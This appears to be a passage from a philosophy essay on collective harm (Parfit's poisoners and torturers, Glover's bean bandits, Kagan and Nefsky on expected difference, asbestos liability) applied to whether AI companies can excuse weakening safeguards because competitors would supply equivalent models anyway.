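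Parfit's rule can also excuse someone. In another of his cases, X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save a different person's life, but only in a way that kills the poisoned man instantly and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should save that person. Y would not have killed the man if X had not poisoned him, so X alone makes up the smallest group.

A company that lowers its safeguards only because a competitor has already done so could claim to be in Y's position. The defence works if the company would otherwise have kept its safeguards, nobody suffers more as a result, and someone benefits. A company that meant to drop them anyway is more like the second gunman. Outsiders can't tell the two cases apart from the release alone, but a policy published beforehand is some evidence of what the company intended.

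Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not refute the defence, because if every company lowered its safeguards only after another had, nobody would go first. In practice, one company could start the process by wrongly believing that a competitor had already lowered its safeguards.

### Beans and torturers

People also say they make no difference when their contribution is small. Jonathan Glover gave the best-known example in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a plate of 100 beans. In the first raid, each bandit eats one villager's lunch. In the next, each bandit takes one bean from every plate, a loss too small for any villager to notice. The bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", as quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), though the villagers lose as much food as in the first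 raid.

Glover answers with what he calls the Principle of Divisibility. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of course notes, the principle treats each person's act in such cases as a fraction of the total harm rather than as zero. The bandits together took 10,000 beans, so each is responsible for taking 100, or one lunch.

If one bandit had stayed at home, the village would have kept 100 more beans. He made a difference, though it was spread over a hundred plates, while the poisoner made none. A company that says its product adds "no meaningful risk" could be in either position. If its chatbot slightly increases the number of scam calls that each of ten million people receives, the company is in the bandit's position, and the total increase may still be large even though the effect on each person is small.

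Dividing the total benefit or harm equally among the participants gives the wrong answer when more people take part than the outcome requires. Parfit imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people can save them by standing on a platform that raises a lift. A fifth person could join the four or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If the five share the credit equally, the fifth person's share is 20 lives, which seems better than saving ten. But the four would have saved the miners anyway, so joining them would save no one extra and leave the ten to die. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it tried to address its "share" of a large harm by spending its safety budget on a filter that stops nobody, when the money could have paid for a defence that works.

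Parfit's version of the bean raid involves a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer used to turn the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times, which caused severe pain. Now each presses a button that turns the switch once on every machine. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

Parfit believes that pain can increase by an amount too small to notice, in which case each torturer still adds a great deal of suffering in total. But he prefers to say that the torturers act wrongly because of what they do together. He imagines a day when only one torturer comes to work and the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. The lone torturer turns each switch once, with no noticeable effect. Parfit is inclined to think this is wrong, but he knows many people who disagree, and they can still condemn the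 thousand torturers as a group.

### Kagan and Nefsky on expected difference

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argues that nobody needs to appeal to groups. He defends consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results, and thinks most people who say they make no difference have ignored the chance that they do.

His main example is buying a chicken from a shop that orders a new crate of 25 whenever it has sold 25. One customer's purchase changes the order only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. The chance of that is 1 in 25, but if it happens, the purchase causes 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected harm is 1/25 × 25, or the suffering of one chicken. If the crates held 100, the chance would be 1 in 100 and the harm 100 chickens, so the expected harm would be the same.

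Kagan thinks Parfit's torturers case is impossible as described. A victim asked whether he is in pain says no when no switches have been turned and yes when all of them have. If no single turn changed how he felt, he would still say no at the end. So at least one turn must make a difference he can feel, and any torturer might be the one who makes it.

The philosopher Julia Nefsky disagrees. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she replies that some acts have no chance of making a difference, and that even when there is a chance, it may be much smaller than the average suggests. She draws here on Mark Budolfson's work on buffers in supply chains, according to the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020). If a shop regularly throws away unsold chickens, a customer who knows this might put the chance of affecting an order at 1 in 10,000. The expected harm would then be 25/10,000,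 or a four-hundredth of a chicken. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, concludes that the appeal to expected consequences fails.

A post on the same blog, *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), replies by comparing the size of the buffer with the number of people who might cooperate. If the buffer is larger, they could not change the outcome even if they all acted together, so it is unsurprising that one of them cannot. If the buffer is smaller, none of them has good reason to be so confident that it will absorb one more purchase.

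Kagan's calculation gives a weaker reason to refuse in the case of AI models. Suppose an attacker asks several companies' models for help and will kill 1,000 people if any of them provides it. One company's refusal saves lives only if every competitor refuses too. The table shows the expected number of lives saved by that refusal if the competitors decide independently.

| Chance that each competitor refuses | One competitor | Four competitors | Nine competitors |
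|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 656 | 387 |
| 50% | 500 | 63 | 2 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.1 | Almost none |

In the shop, a larger crate makes a purchase less likely to matter but increases the harm if it does, and the two effects cancel out. With the AI model, each additional competitor makes a refusal less likely to matter, but the number of deaths the refusal could prevent stays at 1,000. If there are nine careless competitors, each of the ten companies could truthfully say that its refusal would almost certainly save nobody. The expected difference a company makes therefore cannot explain why supplying the model would be wrong in such a case, and anyone who thinks it is wrong needs something like Parfit's appeal to groups.

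Kagan imagines a phone call proving that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. His own purchase would be the 67th and could not affect the store's order, so he sees no consequentialist objection to it, leaving aside its influence on other people.

In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) doubts that merely belonging to a group gives someone a reason to act. Three walkers meet two starving hikers beside a machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One walker has $5 and another has $10, which together buy three bars. The third has only a quarter. Adding it would bring the total to $15.25, which still buys three bars, so the third walker has no moral reason to put it in just to take part. Nefsky thinks a contribution matters only if it can help to bring about the outcome, though she thinks it can help without making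 the difference by itself. *What is the point of helping?* (2019) argues that if people have a reason to act when their contribution would not make the difference by itself, it cannot be the one she identifies.

Her most useful distinction is between open outcomes, which depend on what people do from now on, and closed ones, which are already settled. She imagines ten thousand people who can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. If a machine will fill the cart anyway, each person's reason to give up a pint is much weaker or disappears.

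A company that says someone else will supply the same model is assuming that the outcome is settled whatever it does. This claim is usually a forecast about competitors who are making the same forecast. If five companies each release a model because they expect the other four to do so, all five forecasts come true, even if each company would have held back had it expected the others to hold back. The outcome is more plausibly settled when thousands of people have already downloaded an equivalent model.

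### But-for causation and asbestos

Courts face the same problem when they decide who must pay for an injury. They usually begin with the but-for test, under which a defendant caused an injury only if it would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. This works well for a driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist. But a court that applied the test strictly to the two poisoners would find that neither caused the man's death.

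Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker employed at five mines, none of which protects him from asbestos. Exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a type of cancer. Each company can say that he would have fallen ill anyway from exposure at the other four mines. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable, because they abandon the but-for test when several parties contribute to a harm.

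At least four of the five companies would have had to protect the worker to keep him healthy. Any four would have been enough, so there is no single smallest group, which is a problem for Parfit's rule. He acknowledges that the rule needs an addition for such cases. A court can avoid the problem by asking whether each company wrongly exposed the worker to a dangerous amount of asbestos.

There is also a practical reason to hold all five mines liable. An article in Lawfare argues that the prospect of lawsuits can push AI developers towards safer practices. If courts applied the but-for test strictly, that pressure would disappear when every company was careless, because each could show that the others would have caused the harm anyway. If each mine expects to pay, each has a reason to protect its workers, and the worker stays healthy if at least four mines do so.

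Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims when several models contribute to harming one person, for example by producing sexual images without consent. They add that a company that adopts a safeguard and later weakens it because of a competitor would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. They present this as a risk in principle, not as settled law.

The comparison with the asbestos case is closest when a victim suffers from the output of several models, as the worker breathed dust in several mines. It is looser when an attacker uses one company's model but could have used another's. The second company contributed nothing to the attack. The first did help, and can say only that the attacker would have found help elsewhere. A dealer who illegally sells a gun to a murderer could say the same about other dealers, and few people would think it cleared him.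 The asbestos companies had also failed in a duty to their own workers. Someone suing an AI company would still have to show that it had been careless, not just that its model was involved.

### The consistency argument

If a new tool does the same harm as an old one, that supports rejecting both as well as accepting both, as with gas shells and torpedoes. Defenders of the new tool often say instead that anyone who accepts the old one has to accept the new one too.

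The argument for accepting the new tool works if people have weighed the old tool's harms against its benefits and found it worth having, and if the new tool offers similar benefits. The argument is much weaker if people have only become used to the old tool. By Alex Wellerstein's reasoning about the fire raids on Japan, the resemblance between Hiroshima and Tokyo justifies the bombing of Hiroshima only if the burning of Tokyo was justified, so the moral question covers both attacks.

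People can also treat two equally harmful tools differently without being inconsistent. It may be easy to block a dangerous answer in a chatbot but impossible to remove the same material from every website and library. But if the new tool adds no risk, blocking it alone protects nobody, so critics who want to restrict only that tool also need to justify doing so.

People who want to restrict a new tool when an existing one does the same harm may intend to restrict both. A shopkeeper with two unlocked doors gains nothing by locking only one, but has to lock one of them first. Restricting the new tool can make sense as part of a realistic plan to restrict the old one, or to keep a second source of the harm from making that plan harder. This reason no longer applies if nobody can or will restrict the old tool.

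### When making no difference is a good excuse

Parfit gives a case in which the excuse works. A water cart for thirsty men holds a thousand pints and is already full. Someone who arrives with another pint has no moral reason to add it, because it would only run down the drain.

Suppliers can be in a similar position. Suppose a small website hosts a copy of a model that thousands of other sites also offer. Hospitals use the site because it is reliable. Taking the model down would seriously disrupt their work, but no attacker would lose access and no other site would follow the example. The site therefore has a good excuse for keeping the model up.

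The excuse weakens as abstaining requires less sacrifice, because even a very small chance of preventing a disaster can then justify it. Parfit points out that a nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, which amounts to one expected death. If a company already has a working filter, even a slight doubt about its competitors may be reason enough to keep the filter.

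The excuse is also weaker if the supplier is only guessing that its refusal would make no difference. Kagan's shopper had proof of what everyone else would do, whereas an AI company rarely knows whether attackers have found the alternative or can use it. Kagan also acknowledges that one person's act often influences others significantly, and that this influence may be decisive. A leading AI company that drops a safeguard gives its competitors a reason to do the same, so it has a weaker excuse than an obscure website, even if their models are identical.

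Critics who reject the excuse of making no difference sometimes use examples in which the action does make a difference. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a careless laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and asks whether discovering an equally careless laboratory would make this acceptable. It would not, but the second laboratory could not use the excuse, because it nearly doubles the danger if the two risks are independent. The post accepts that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a good excuse, though probably not for putting everyone's lives at risk.

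Some people would refuse to take part in a harm even when refusing won't change the outcome. A doctor may decline to give a lethal injection at an execution, knowing that a colleague will give it instead. Nefsky separates the question of whether people have a reason not to be a cause of an inevitable harm from the question of how to prevent harm. Someone who thinks it matters who does the killing will see a reason for the doctor to refuse, though perhaps not one strong enough to outweigh everything the doctor might lose, while people who care only about results will see no value in the refusal, especially if the doctor loses a job over it.

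Even a company with a good excuse for supplying a model may have other obligations. Parfit argues that a person who has done the best possible thing, given what everyone else is doing, should still ask whether they belong to a group that could have done better together. If they could have persuaded the group to do better, they ought to have done so. A company that cannot prevent harm by withholding its own model might still prevent some by supporting a common standard or a law that binds its competitors.
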